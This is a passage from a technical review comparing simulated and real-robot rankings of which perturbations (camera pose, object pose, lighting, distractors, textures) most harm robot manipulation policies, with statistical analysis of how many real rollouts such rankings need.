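The reported success of 90–100% under lighting changes applies only to π0.5. π0-FAST fell to 70% in dim light. π0 also succeeded 70% of the time in dim light, but never with new shadows or an overexposed image. The paper also reports that new textures lowered success by less than 5%, but its table has no base condition to check this against. π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time with new backgrounds, so if that figure is right for π0.5, its base success rate was below about 90%, and most of the lighting changes must have raised it.

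Moving the wrist camera hurt all three policies more than moving the external one. The team also trained a neural network to estimate which camera positions were most likely when a rollout succeeded. The estimates clustered tightly around the usual position for the wrist camera but spread more widely for the external one. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' simulated tests, covering the wrist camera did more harm than covering the external one.

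RoboLab's only real-world check concerns policy agreement: four policies ranked in the same order as in RoboArena's real-robot evaluations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds seven kinds of change to LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. *LoopVLA* (2026) defines "layout" as the arrangement of the objects, "robot start" as the arm's initial position, and "noise" as corruption of the camera image. These are the average success rates, in percent, for OpenVLA and its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT.

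| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Robot start | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Language | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |

Changes to the camera and the robot's starting state are the two most harmful for both OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and changes to the background are the least harmful. Lighting ranks third for OpenVLA but sixth for OpenVLA-OFT.

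### Two real-robot rankings

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation and tested it on a real two-armed robot in five tasks, including clicking a bell and stacking two bowls. They trained ten versions of the policy, varying none, one, several or all of five factors during training: background, lighting, distractors, camera position and table height.

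The real-robot tests changed the tablecloth, the lighting or the objects to be handled, or added two, four or eight distractors. The version of the policy trained with everything varied succeeded in 50.8% of base rollouts. Its success rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with distractors, 13.1 with new tablecloths, 9.4 with new objects and 6.1 with new lighting.

Jin and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in simulation, but they published only a single combined score for each task, so there is no simulated ranking of factors to compare. However, averaged over the five tasks, the ten policy versions rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot.

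*ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns one photograph into a simulated scene. For each of ten real tasks, the researchers fine-tuned one π0.5 policy on 30 real demonstrations and another on a mixture of real and simulated ones. They then applied six changes to the real scenes and ran 30 rollouts per task.

| Change on the robot | Real data: success | Real data: drop (points) | Mixed data: success | Mixed data: drop (points) |
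|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | – | 41.7% | – |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 5.7% | 27.0 | 23.3% | 18.4 |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 19.4 | 31.7% | 10.0 |
| Object moved about 10 cm | 16.7% | 16.0 | 33.0% | 8.7 |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7% | 7.0 | 35.0% | 6.7 |
| Room light off | 26.3% | 6.4 | 37.3% | 4.4 |
| Cubes and fruit added | 29.0% | 3.7 | 39.0% | 2.7 |

Both policies have the same sensitivity ranking. Zhang and colleagues report that average "relative" degradation fell from 13% to 8%, but these figures are drops in percentage points, and the relative drops are about 41% and 20%.

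The six changes were simulated only in the training data for the mixed policy. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulated tests on the unaltered scenes, so the correlation of 0.887 between simulated and real success over the ten tasks measures agreement about tasks, not about the six changes.

### The rankings side by side

In the next table, rank 1 is the most harmful change. The RT-1 rows come from SIMPLER and use signed drops. The PerAct row comes from THE COLOSSEUM, the diffusion-policy rows come from RoboART, and the rows for five VLAs come from *A Practical Recipe*, which tested them in REALM.

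The π0.5 rows compare RoboLab's simulated ranks with Zhang and colleagues' real-robot ranks, and the OpenVLA-OFT rows do the same for LIBERO-Plus and Jin and colleagues. The two studies in each pair test the same policy design but use different tasks, scenes and fine-tuning data. ManiGuard has no row because its robot results combine colour and position changes.

| Factor | Policy | Simulated rank | Real rank | Matched test? |
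|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | RT-1 | 5 of 5 | 4 or 5 of 5 | Partly |
| Lighting (with blur and contrast) | Five VLAs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Lighting | Diffusion policy | Blue light in top 3 of 12 | Moderate harm | Yes |
| Lighting | π0.5 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Lighting | OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 7 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Colour and texture (table) | RT-1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 (one tie) | Partly |
| Colour and texture (object colour) | PerAct | 1 of 12 | Severe harm | Partly |
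| Colour and texture (table mat) | Diffusion policy | Blue mat in top 3 of 12 | Moderate harm | Yes |
| Colour and texture (table, background) | π0.5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | No |
| Colour and texture | OpenVLA-OFT | 7 of 7 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Distractors | RT-1 | 4 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 | Partly |
| Distractors | Diffusion policy | Outside top 3 of 12 | Little harm | Yes |
| Distractors | π0.5 | – | 6 of 6 | No |
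| Distractors | OpenVLA-OFT | – | 1 of 4 | No |
| Camera pose | RT-1 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Partly |
| Camera pose | π0.5 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | No |
| Camera pose | OpenVLA-OFT | 2 of 7 | – | No |
| Object pose | Five VLAs | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Object pose | π0.5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 | No |
| Object pose (layout) | OpenVLA-OFT | 3 of 7 | – | No |

Lighting is at or near the bottom of the harm rankings in both simulated and real-robot tests for every policy except RoboART's, which was tested under intensely coloured lights. Camera pose is at or near the top in every row that includes it, although it did less harm to the depth-based PerAct and ranked only eighth of 15 in REALM's own simulated tests. Object pose ranks second or third every time.

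Across studies, colour and texture rank anywhere from the most to the least damaging change. Much of that spread arises because the category includes the colour of the object to be grasped, a pattern under it and the wall behind it. A policy may need to recognize the object's colour but can often ignore the wall.

The studies disagree most about distractors, and both of the conflicting results come from real-robot tests. Distractors did the most harm in Jin and colleagues' study and the least in Zhang and colleagues'. Since real-robot results from two laboratories can differ this much, a mismatch between one team's simulation and another team's robot is weak evidence against the simulator. At least four things could cause such mismatches.

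### Changes of unequal strength

π0.5 appears to be a success for simulation. RoboLab and Zhang and colleagues have four factors in common, and both rank them camera pose, object pose, texture and lighting. Two random orders of four would match one time in 24.

However, RoboLab's averages include stronger changes than those Zhang and colleagues tested on their robot. The closest simulated settings are probably an object moved by up to 10 cm (95% success), dim light (90%), a new table texture (87.5%) and a moved external camera (85%). With these settings, object pose is the least harmful of the four factors, and the Spearman correlation with the real ranking falls from 1.0 to 0.4. In RoboLab, π0.5's success rate dropped only when objects moved by up to 30 cm, to 62.5%, whereas a shift of about 10 cm halved success on the real robot.

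Strength alone can't account for that difference, because the policies were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on only 30 real demonstrations per task. If the object stood in nearly the same place in all of them, moving it 10 cm would be a much larger change for that policy than for one trained on thousands of varied scenes. Distractor counts are also hard to compare, because eight objects on a small table may block the arm as well as confuse the policy, while a few pieces of fruit may do neither.

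### Different policies and training data

Jin and colleagues' results give the cleanest evidence for any of the four explanations, because only the simulated training data differed between versions. The robot, tasks, policy design and real changes stayed the same. The table shows success rates on the real robot, in percent, for four of their ten versions, over 120 base rollouts and 360 under each change.

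| Varied in training | Base | Lighting | New objects | Tablecloths | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Distractors | 13.3 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Backgrounds | 23.3 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 7.8 |
| All five factors | 50.8 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 25.3 |

Distractors are the most harmful change for the version trained with nothing varied, but they tie with lighting as the least harmful for the version trained with distractors. Successes with distractors present rose from 14 to 32 out of 360, while successes under each of the other three changes shifted by five or fewer. Similarly, training with varied backgrounds moved tablecloths from the second most harmful change to the least harmful, though lighting was almost level with them.

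The success rates are low, so the exact order within a row is uncertain. The results also can't show how much a policy's design matters, because all four versions use the same design.

Comparisons between designs show large differences, but the policies usually differ in training as well. In RoboLab, averaged over the two cameras, camera pose does the most harm and lighting the least for π0.5 and π0-FAST. For π0, lighting does the most harm and camera pose the least, though lighting and object pose are less than a point apart. In LIBERO-Plus, the worst change for OpenVLA-OFT was the robot's starting position. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96.2% of the time under that change, two points below its rate in the original scenes. It loses more with new backgrounds (94.1%), while camera viewpoint and large changes of layout remain unsolved. A ranking of factors from 2025 may be a poor guide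 to a policy from late 2026, even in the same simulator.

### Faults in the simulated picture or movement

A simulator's images can also distort results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) isolated one such fault by damaging only the background of simulated scenes. They built the scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as many soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Where the photographs give poor coverage, the result can have holes, warped surfaces or stray blobs in mid-air, called "floaters".

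One study tested two π0.5-based policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated rollouts per policy. In the undamaged scenes, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons. Guessing would get at least eight right about 2% of the time. The one miss may not be a simulator error, because the two policies' real scores differed by a single success.

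| Background | Comparisons that match the robot |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 8 of 9 |
| Warped table surface | 8 of 9 |
| Hole in the ceiling (two sizes) | 7 of 9 |
| Floaters (three heights) | 7 of 9 |
| Central camera view only | 8 of 9 |
| Central view, one continuous 30% of frames missing | 7 of 9 |
| Central view, random 30% of frames missing | 6 of 9 |

The extra error from the holes and floaters came from one comparison that was already almost tied, at 15 successes to 14. But the damage also affected clearer comparisons. In one pen task, the larger ceiling hole changed the score from 25–1 to 7–4. The better policy still won but lost most of its successes. The hole was far from the pen and the table, but these policies use wide-angle wrist cameras, so the ceiling is often in view.

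This matters for factor rankings too, although Nishizawa and colleagues compared only policies. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 80 base rollouts, its success rate can't fall much under any change. A defect's effect also doesn't cancel between the base condition and a perturbation if the perturbation changes how much of the defect the camera sees, as moving the camera would. Developers can't rely on image-quality scores to identify such scenes. Nishizawa and colleagues tested five methods that used these scores to predict which comparisons would match the robot. The best was right in 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that every scene was reliable would have been right in 35.

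Background damage can't be the only cause of the error, since simulated success rates were off by an average of 31 points even in the undamaged scenes. The simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so grasped objects never slip. The study can't separate the effect of this rule from the effects of the estimated friction, the object models or the remaining visual differences.

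*X2Real* shows why such faults matter more for some tasks than others. When precision tasks were added, its correlation between simulated and real success fell from 0.96 to 0.74, while the correlation for partial progress fell less, from 0.99 to 0.84. The policy was trained only on real data, and the team had tuned the simulated arm to follow real movements to within millimetres.

Even where the success rates were close, the policy behaved differently in simulation and on the real robot. It put a spoon in a bowl in every real rollout and in 80% of simulated ones. On the robot it picked up the spoon on the first try, but in simulation it needed repeated attempts in nearly every episode, and ten in one of them. In the task of putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, a bad placement could fold the legs, leaving the policy in a situation it had never encountered.

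Task type could therefore change the ranking of which factors hurt a policy most. If a new tablecloth makes the first grasp less accurate, a policy that can retry may only take longer on an easy task but fail a precision task. X2Real didn't test each factor separately, so this remains a prediction. It also couldn't determine whether the simulator's physics, the controller or the rendering caused the extra attempts.

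Another result suggests that a simulator's faults can change success rates a lot without changing which factors do the most harm. Jin and colleagues trained two more versions with all five factors varied, one with crude rendering and one with almost no gravity or friction. Base success on the real robot fell from 50.8% to 19.2% with crude rendering and to 41.7% with almost no gravity or friction. For both versions, distractors still did the most harm on the robot and tablecloths came second. However, these faults were in the training simulator, so a faulty *test* simulator might still get the order wrong.

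### Hardware that alters the change

Sometimes the robot's equipment weakens the change before the policy receives the image. Automatic exposure is the best-documented case, as in Cowling's dimmed room. It could help explain why lighting changes do so little harm in the real-robot rows of the table. Zhang and colleagues' two policies lost only 6.4 and 4.4 points when the room light was switched off, and Jin and colleagues' best-trained version lost 6.1 points under new light positions and colours.

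We can't tell from the success rates whether the camera corrected the image or the policy tolerated a darker one. Other light in the room could have had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues' mixed policy had also trained on simulated lighting changes, which may be why its success rate fell less.

Automatic exposure could affect other factors too. A dark tablecloth can make the camera brighten the whole picture, so a texture test partly measures the effect of brightness. Software can also weaken a change, as recalibration did for PerAct when its camera moved. But neither exposure control nor recalibration explains why distractors ranked first in one real-robot study and last in another, because neither removes objects from the table.

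## How many real rollouts a factor ranking needs

Two rankings can also disagree by chance. With few rollouts, two accurate tests of the same policy can easily put the factors in different orders. Chance doesn't explain the conflict over distractors, since Jin et al. and Zhang et al. each ran at least 300 real rollouts under every change, but most real-robot rankings rest on far fewer.

### Separating two factors

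Suppose a policy's true success rate is close to 50% under both new lighting and new distractors. A success rate measured from n rollouts then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n. The order of the two factors depends on the difference between their drops:

(base − lighting) − (base − distractors) = distractors − lighting.

The base success rate cancels, so an error in measuring it can't change the order. The other two rates have separate errors whose variances add up, and the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is

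√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

A true difference of 10 points equals two standard errors when √(0.5/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 0.5/0.0025 = 200 rollouts per factor.

| Rollouts per factor | Standard error (points) | Gap equal to two standard errors (points) | Chance of misordering a true 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 45 | 33% |
| 30 | 13 | 26 | 22% |
| 100 | 7 | 14 | 8% |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 2% |

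The last column counts a tie as half a mistake. With ten rollouts, the number in each of Cowling's lighting blocks, the test gets the order wrong a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

Even 200 rollouts are not many, because if the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap falls short of that about half the time. According to a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 356 rollouts each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Around 50% success, the same calculation gives about 390. Measured success rates vary less near 0% or 100%, so at 90% success the two-standard-error criterion requires 72 rollouts instead of 200.

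Ranking five factors whose drops are 10 points apart takes 1,000 rollouts at 200 per factor, or more than 33 hours at two minutes per rollout. The ranking would still have up to a 9% chance of containing an error, because any of the four neighbouring pairs could come out reversed.

Few of the real-robot studies come near this. Majumdar and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per change, at which two standard errors equal a gap of 32 points. The gap is 24 points for Xie and colleagues, who ran 36 rollouts for most factors, and 21 for *A Practical Recipe*, which used about 45 real rollouts for each policy and group of changes. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), estimates that measuring just one success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 real rollouts. *RoboLab* recommends at least that many per task for its simulated tests.

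All these figures assume that the rollouts are independent samples of the factor, but 60 rollouts on one new tablecloth mostly measure the effect of that tablecloth. Suppose the true success rate varies between tablecloths with a standard deviation of 15 points. Sixty rollouts divided between two tablecloths then estimate the average effect of a new tablecloth with a standard error of about 12 points. Dividing them among twelve tablecloths reduces the standard error to 7.5 points, and the only extra robot time is for changing the cloth more often.

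### What a match among five factors can prove

Five factors can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. If a simulator's ranking were random, this is how often it would agree with the real one:

| Agreement | Orders out of 120 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (ρ = 1) | 1 | 0.8% |
| ρ of 0.9 or more | 5 | 4.2% |
| ρ of 0.8 or more | 8 | 6.7% |
| ρ of 0.7 or more | 14 | 11.7% |

The five orders in the second row are the perfect match and the four that swap one pair of neighbouring factors. A single published ranking of five factors must be one of these to pass the usual 5% threshold, so even a ρ of 0.8 misses it. As the first table shows, noise in the real tests alone will often cause a swap.

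Beating chance also means only that the simulator's ranking is probably better than random, and is little evidence of how good it is. Hu and colleagues' *FabricBench* is an example, although it ranks six cloth-handling tasks rather than factors. The simulated and real orders differ by one swap, which gives the ρ of 0.94. Random orders of six would agree that well less than 1% of the time, but the 95% interval around the 0.94 runs from 0.26 to 0.99.

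The interval is wide because the real results are close together. Out of 20 attempts per task, the policy succeeded 17, 14, 13, 11, 10 and 7 times, so one to three successes separate each task from the next. Hu and colleagues computed the interval by bootstrapping, drawing new sets of rollouts at random from the recorded ones and recalculating ρ each time. The lower end is probably too low, since resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. But they kept the six tasks fixed, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that ρ would have been lower with six other tasks.

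Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, ran into the same limit when they compared two simulated copies of one robot workspace. They built one with the reconstruction software of their employer, Kaedim, and the other with an open-source recipe. An outside company ran and graded the real trials. Over ten combinations of task and policy, with 20 rollouts each, the correlation with the real scores was 0.90 for Kaedim's version and 0.51 for the other. Although the gap is large, its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.87, which includes zero. The average error in the scores did separate the two versions, at 7 points for Kaedim's and 17.5 for the other.

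Verma and colleagues also chose not to report MMRV. With only two policies, it would depend on which one did better at each task on the real robot, and 20 rollouts were enough to determine that for only two of the five tasks. It would help if more studies checked how certain the real ranking is before scoring a simulator against it.

### The noise ceiling

Noise in the real tests also limits the correlation that even a perfect simulator can reach. Let tᵢ be the true drop for factor i. A perfect simulator, run so many times that its own noise is negligible, gives xᵢ = tᵢ. The real tests give yᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the chance error from a limited number of rollouts. The errors have nothing to do with the true drops, so the covariance of x and y is just the variance of t, and

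r = Var(t) / √[Var(t) × (Var(t) + Var(e))] = √[Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))].

If the true drops have a standard deviation of 0.15, Var(t) is 0.0225. With success near 50% and 20 real rollouts per factor, Var(e) is 0.25/20 = 0.0125. The expected correlation is then √(0.0225/0.035), or about 0.80. An error in the base rate shifts every measured drop by the same amount, so it does not affect r.

| Real rollouts per factor | Ceiling if true drops have a standard deviation of 15 points | Ceiling if it is 5 points |
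|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The spread of 15 points is realistic for some policies. The standard deviation is about 20 points across the five drops that Xie and colleagues measured for RT-1, and about 9 points across the six for Zhang and colleagues' policy trained on real data. A robust policy loses little under any change, so its drops lie close together and its ceiling is low. So as policies improve, a simulator of the same quality will seem to agree less well with the robot unless the real tests use more rollouts.

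The ceiling is the value r would approach with a very large number of factors. A single study with five factors and 20 rollouts per factor could find an r anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.99, even if the simulator were perfect. A published r above the ceiling is therefore not a sign of misconduct, but it is probably partly due to luck.

Dividing the measured r by the ceiling can estimate what r would be without noise. For example, a measured r of 0.72 with a ceiling of 0.80 becomes 0.90. But with five factors, the measured r and the ceiling are both too uncertain for the estimate to mean much.

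Noise in the simulated results lowers the ceiling further. With 20 rollouts per factor in both domains and a spread of 15 points, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.64. This noise is largely avoidable, since extra simulated rollouts take little effort, but it does occur. Verma and colleagues ran one combination of task and policy three times with the same settings, using 20 simulated rollouts each time, and the average scores were 17%, 30% and 33% of the maximum.

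*RoboWorld* (2026) compares a video model with RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard. The correlation between the two across eight policies rose with the number of trials. *RoboWorld* attributes this to the wider range of tasks and scenes, but less noise would also raise the correlation.

### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few real ones

A simulator is still useful if the size of its error is known. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measure the simulator's error with a small number of real rollouts, then subtract it from the estimate from a large simulated sample. Their method, SureSim, uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference.

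The experimenter draws n + N scenes at random, simulates all of them, and picks n at random to run on the robot as well. Let Yᵢ be the real score in scene i and fᵢ the simulated score in a copy of the same scene. The estimate of the real average is

(1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n paired scenes + (1/(n + N)) Σfᵢ over all n + N scenes.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 11 of 20 real rollouts and in 14 of the 20 simulated copies. The simulator then overestimates the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 66% of all the simulated scenes, the corrected estimate is 66 − 15 = 51%.

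The method assumes that the scenes are drawn independently from the conditions the user cares about, that each real run has a matching simulated run, and that scores have a known minimum and maximum. It doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate.

Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the assumption about the scenes. They had about 120 real objects with simulated copies, and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library. The extra objects were harder for one policy, π0, which averaged 0.77 on them in simulation and 0.82 on the copies of the real objects. The correction can't remove this kind of difference. The reported averages imply a corrected estimate of about 0.78, although the real score averaged 0.825.

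Whether SureSim saves any robot time depends on how closely the paired results match. With a very large simulated sample, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n differences, so the method helps only if

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y).

If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between the paired results.

| Policy and test | Correlation of pairs | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
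|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four start positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, π0 did almost equally well with every object, averaging 0.98 on the robot. With so little variation in the real scores to predict, the simulation results only added noise. A robust policy can therefore make SureSim useless, just as it lowers the noise ceiling.

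The diffusion policy's result also took more robot time than the sample size suggests. Each of its 60 "trials" was an object's average score over five real rollouts, paired with an average over 100 simulated ones. Averaging removes much of the luck in single attempts, so the real and simulated scores match more closely.

Pairs of single pass-or-fail rollouts match much less well. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to estimate how often two policies grasped a letter-shaped block. For π0.5, three sets of 20 real rollouts gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. Combining each set with 1,000 simulated rollouts gave 70%, 66% and 71%. The rate over 300 separate real rollouts was 65%.

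The paired results don't support the apparent large gain in precision. Simulation and robot disagreed in 19 of π0.5's 60 pairs, which makes Var(Y − f) about 0.31, while Var(Y) is 0.22. For π0, the figures are 0.25 and 0.24. By SureSim's condition, simulation should not have improved precision for either policy. The narrower spread rests on three sets per policy and may not repeat.

To rank factors this way, an experimenter would need separate pairs for each factor, because a correction measured only in the base condition shifts every factor's success rate equally and leaves the simulated ranking unchanged. If pairing reduces the number of real rollouts by 20–25%, each factor needs 150 to 160 instead of 200, so the full ranking still takes many real rollouts. Unpaired rollouts are an alternative where matching scenes one to one is impractical. *X4Val* (2026) combined 5,000 simulated rollouts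 of a block-stacking task with 100 unpaired real ones to reduce the variance of the real estimate.

### A plan for six factors and 300 real rollouts

A team can get more information from a fixed budget of real rollouts if it uses simulation to choose what to test on the robot. Suppose the team has 300 real rollouts, about ten hours at two minutes each, and wants to know which of six factors to work on. All the numbers below are invented.

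To screen the factors, the team runs 1,000 simulated rollouts in the base condition and under each factor, with many settings per factor. It then repeats the screening with a different renderer and with weaker and stronger changes. Performance drops by 35 points for camera pose, 24 for object pose, 15 for distractors, 12 for table texture, 3 for lighting and 1 for background. The drop for distractors varies the most between versions of the screening and ranges from 5 to 28 points.

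The team tests camera pose because it is the predicted worst factor, and distractors because their effect is uncertain. Lighting and background both look harmless in simulation, and the team picks lighting because the robot will work next to a window, so a mistake there would matter more. Only testing a factor that looks harmless can reveal a weakness that the simulator misses.

To test the ranking, the team runs 60 real rollouts each in the base condition and under the three factors, and keeps 60 in reserve. It mixes the conditions within each day, uses the same object positions throughout, and gives each factor about twelve settings. It writes down in advance that the simulated ranking passes if camera pose does more harm than lighting by at least two standard errors. If the real gap matches the simulated gap of 32 points, the ranking will pass about 95% of the time.

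If the ranking fails, the team stops using it and runs 20 of the reserve rollouts on each of the three untested factors, which is enough to detect only a very severe weakness. If the ranking passes, the team uses the reserve to test object pose, the second-worst factor in simulation. The table shows a case where the ranking passes.

| Condition | Simulated drop (points) | Real successes out of 60 | Real drop (points) | 95% interval |
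|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 42 | – | – |
| Camera pose | 35 | 21 | 35 | 18 to 52 |
| Object pose | 24 | 30 | 20 | 3 to 37 |
| Distractors | 15 | 27 | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| Table texture | 12 | – | – | – |
| Lighting | 3 | 39 | 5 | −12 to 22 |
| Background | 1 | – | – | – |

Camera pose, at the top of the ranking, does clearly more harm than lighting, at the bottom, so the team can collect training data with varied camera positions first. Object pose and distractors swap places between the simulated and real rankings, but only three rollouts separate them. That is too few to show which does more harm, so it makes sense to treat them as equally urgent. Across the four tested factors, the two rankings have a ρ of 0.8, and a random order would do at least that well one time in six.

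The team could fit more comparisons into the same rollout budget by stopping each one as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. A different paper also titled *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that stays valid however often one checks. When comparing policies, the test needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than fixed batches, and it separated policies faster with partial-progress scores than with pass-or-fail ones.

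Using the simulated ranking to guide these comparisons too may save few real rollouts. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach for ranking policies. Its method allocates its allowance for error first to the pairs that a simulator or video model predicts will be easy to separate, and the limit on wrong conclusions holds even if the predictions are useless. On a towel-folding task, good predictions (r = 0.89) reduced the real rollouts needed only from 204 to 195. If the same holds for factors, simulation saves robot time mainly by showing which comparisons to skip.

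Evaluators can also choose the settings within a factor based on the results so far. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint on a real robot, without simulation. After each rollout they refitted a statistical model of the policy's score over all the combinations, then tested a combination expected to be especially informative. This typically saved 20 to 40 rollouts out of 100 compared with choosing combinations at random.

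### Which decisions need real measurements

The plan suits decisions where a mistake is easy to correct, such as what to test next or where to collect more demonstrations. If the team collects data on distractors when object pose was a slightly bigger problem, it loses some time but still improves the policy.

The lighting result doesn't show that lighting is harmless, since the interval includes a loss of 22 points. Even if the measured drop were zero, the team would need about 160 rollouts in the base condition and another 160 in the new lighting to exclude a loss of more than 10 points at this success rate.

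Estimating an absolute failure rate also requires real rollouts, even with a correction like SureSim's. Yang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given its simulated success rate. They leave this to future experiments, and calibrating the estimate would take many real results matched to simulated ones.

Safety clearance needs the most real data, because the events that matter are rare. If a robot completes n rollouts without an accident, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 accident-free rollouts under the conditions being tested. Simulated rollouts can't replace real ones. In simulation, none of ManiGuard's roughly 4,000 engaged Clutter rollouts had a violation. The same formula would put the violation rate below 0.1%, but on the real robot it was 32%.
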